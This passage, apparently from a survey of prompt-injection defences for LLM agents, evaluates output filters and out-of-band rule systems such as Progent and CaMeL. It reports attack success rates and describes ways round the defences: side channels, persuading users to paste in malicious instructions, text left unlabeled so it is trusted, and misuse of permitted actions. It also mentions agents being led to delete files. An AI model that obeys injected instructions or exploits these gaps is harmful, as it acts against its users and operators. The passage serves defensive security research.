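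The combined defences also did well without the filter. Of the 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low to include one exact secret. Every defence in that combination had broken by round 277 when tested alone. This is encouraging evidence for layering defences, although it comes from one campaign, and the scoring here also misses encoded secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security tests of this kind.

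An output filter helps protect a known password, but many injections don't aim to reveal fixed text. If an agent follows an instruction to delete a file, its reply may contain nothing unusual. The secrets in this experiment also didn't need to be in the system prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations to separate software so the model never sees the credentials.

### Rules outside the model

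An out-of-band defence controls an agent's actions through software outside the model. For example, an agent summarising a user's email might have permission to read messages but not to send them. An injection could still cause the model to try to send one, but the software would block the action. Unlike a detector, this software does not need to recognise malicious text.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, so it can stop private data from going to an unauthorised recipient. Their developers report that, on fixed attacks, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

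Narisetty and colleagues warn that these figures come from the same kind of test that had made many detectors look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty's team therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the team wrote with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

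Progent held up in this test, but the adaptive attack was not very demanding. The attack did slightly worse than the fixed ones, and the researchers used only one hand-written template against one small model. They did not try an automated search that keeps revising its attack, and they say a gradient-based attack remains untested. They call the result consistent with out-of-band defences being harder to defeat than detectors, but don't claim to have proved it.

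They tested none of the other out-of-band defences, so the study can't show which would break. Some evidence comes from the defences' own developers. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels, which can reveal private information indirectly through the system's behaviour, and Progent's developers attacked the language model that updates its rules. *AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark behind some of the attack collections described earlier, also evaluates Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks.

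Out-of-band defences can also make an agent less useful or more expensive. In its developers' tests, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. RTBAS, which tracks the flow of information between tools, reduced usefulness by about 2% in its own developers' tests. Because the tests differed, these results don't show which system reduces usefulness more. CaMeL also requires developers to rewrite the agent, whereas Progent can work with an existing one.

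Restricting actions, unlike removing suspicious text, can preserve content the user needs. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an injection either by processing it as data or by suppressing it, and that a test of security alone can't distinguish the two. If a user wants a full translation of an email, leaving out a suspicious sentence makes the translation incomplete. A rule that only blocks unauthorised actions can leave the sentence in place. PromptGuard, which tends to discard whole tool results, can remove much more than one sentence.

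The rules still depend on correct information about which text is trustworthy. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so an attacker can get a malicious instruction treated as trusted by persuading a user to paste it in. A programmer's mistake can have the same effect. FIDES, another system that tracks the source of data, trusts unlabeled text by default, so a programmer who forgets to label untrusted text makes it trusted.

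An attacker can also try to misuse an action that the rules allow. In the refund example from *Blocking at the Boundary*, a rule that allows refunds to genuine customers would have permitted the duplicate payment. To stop it, the operator would have needed to anticipate the problem and limit each order to one refund.
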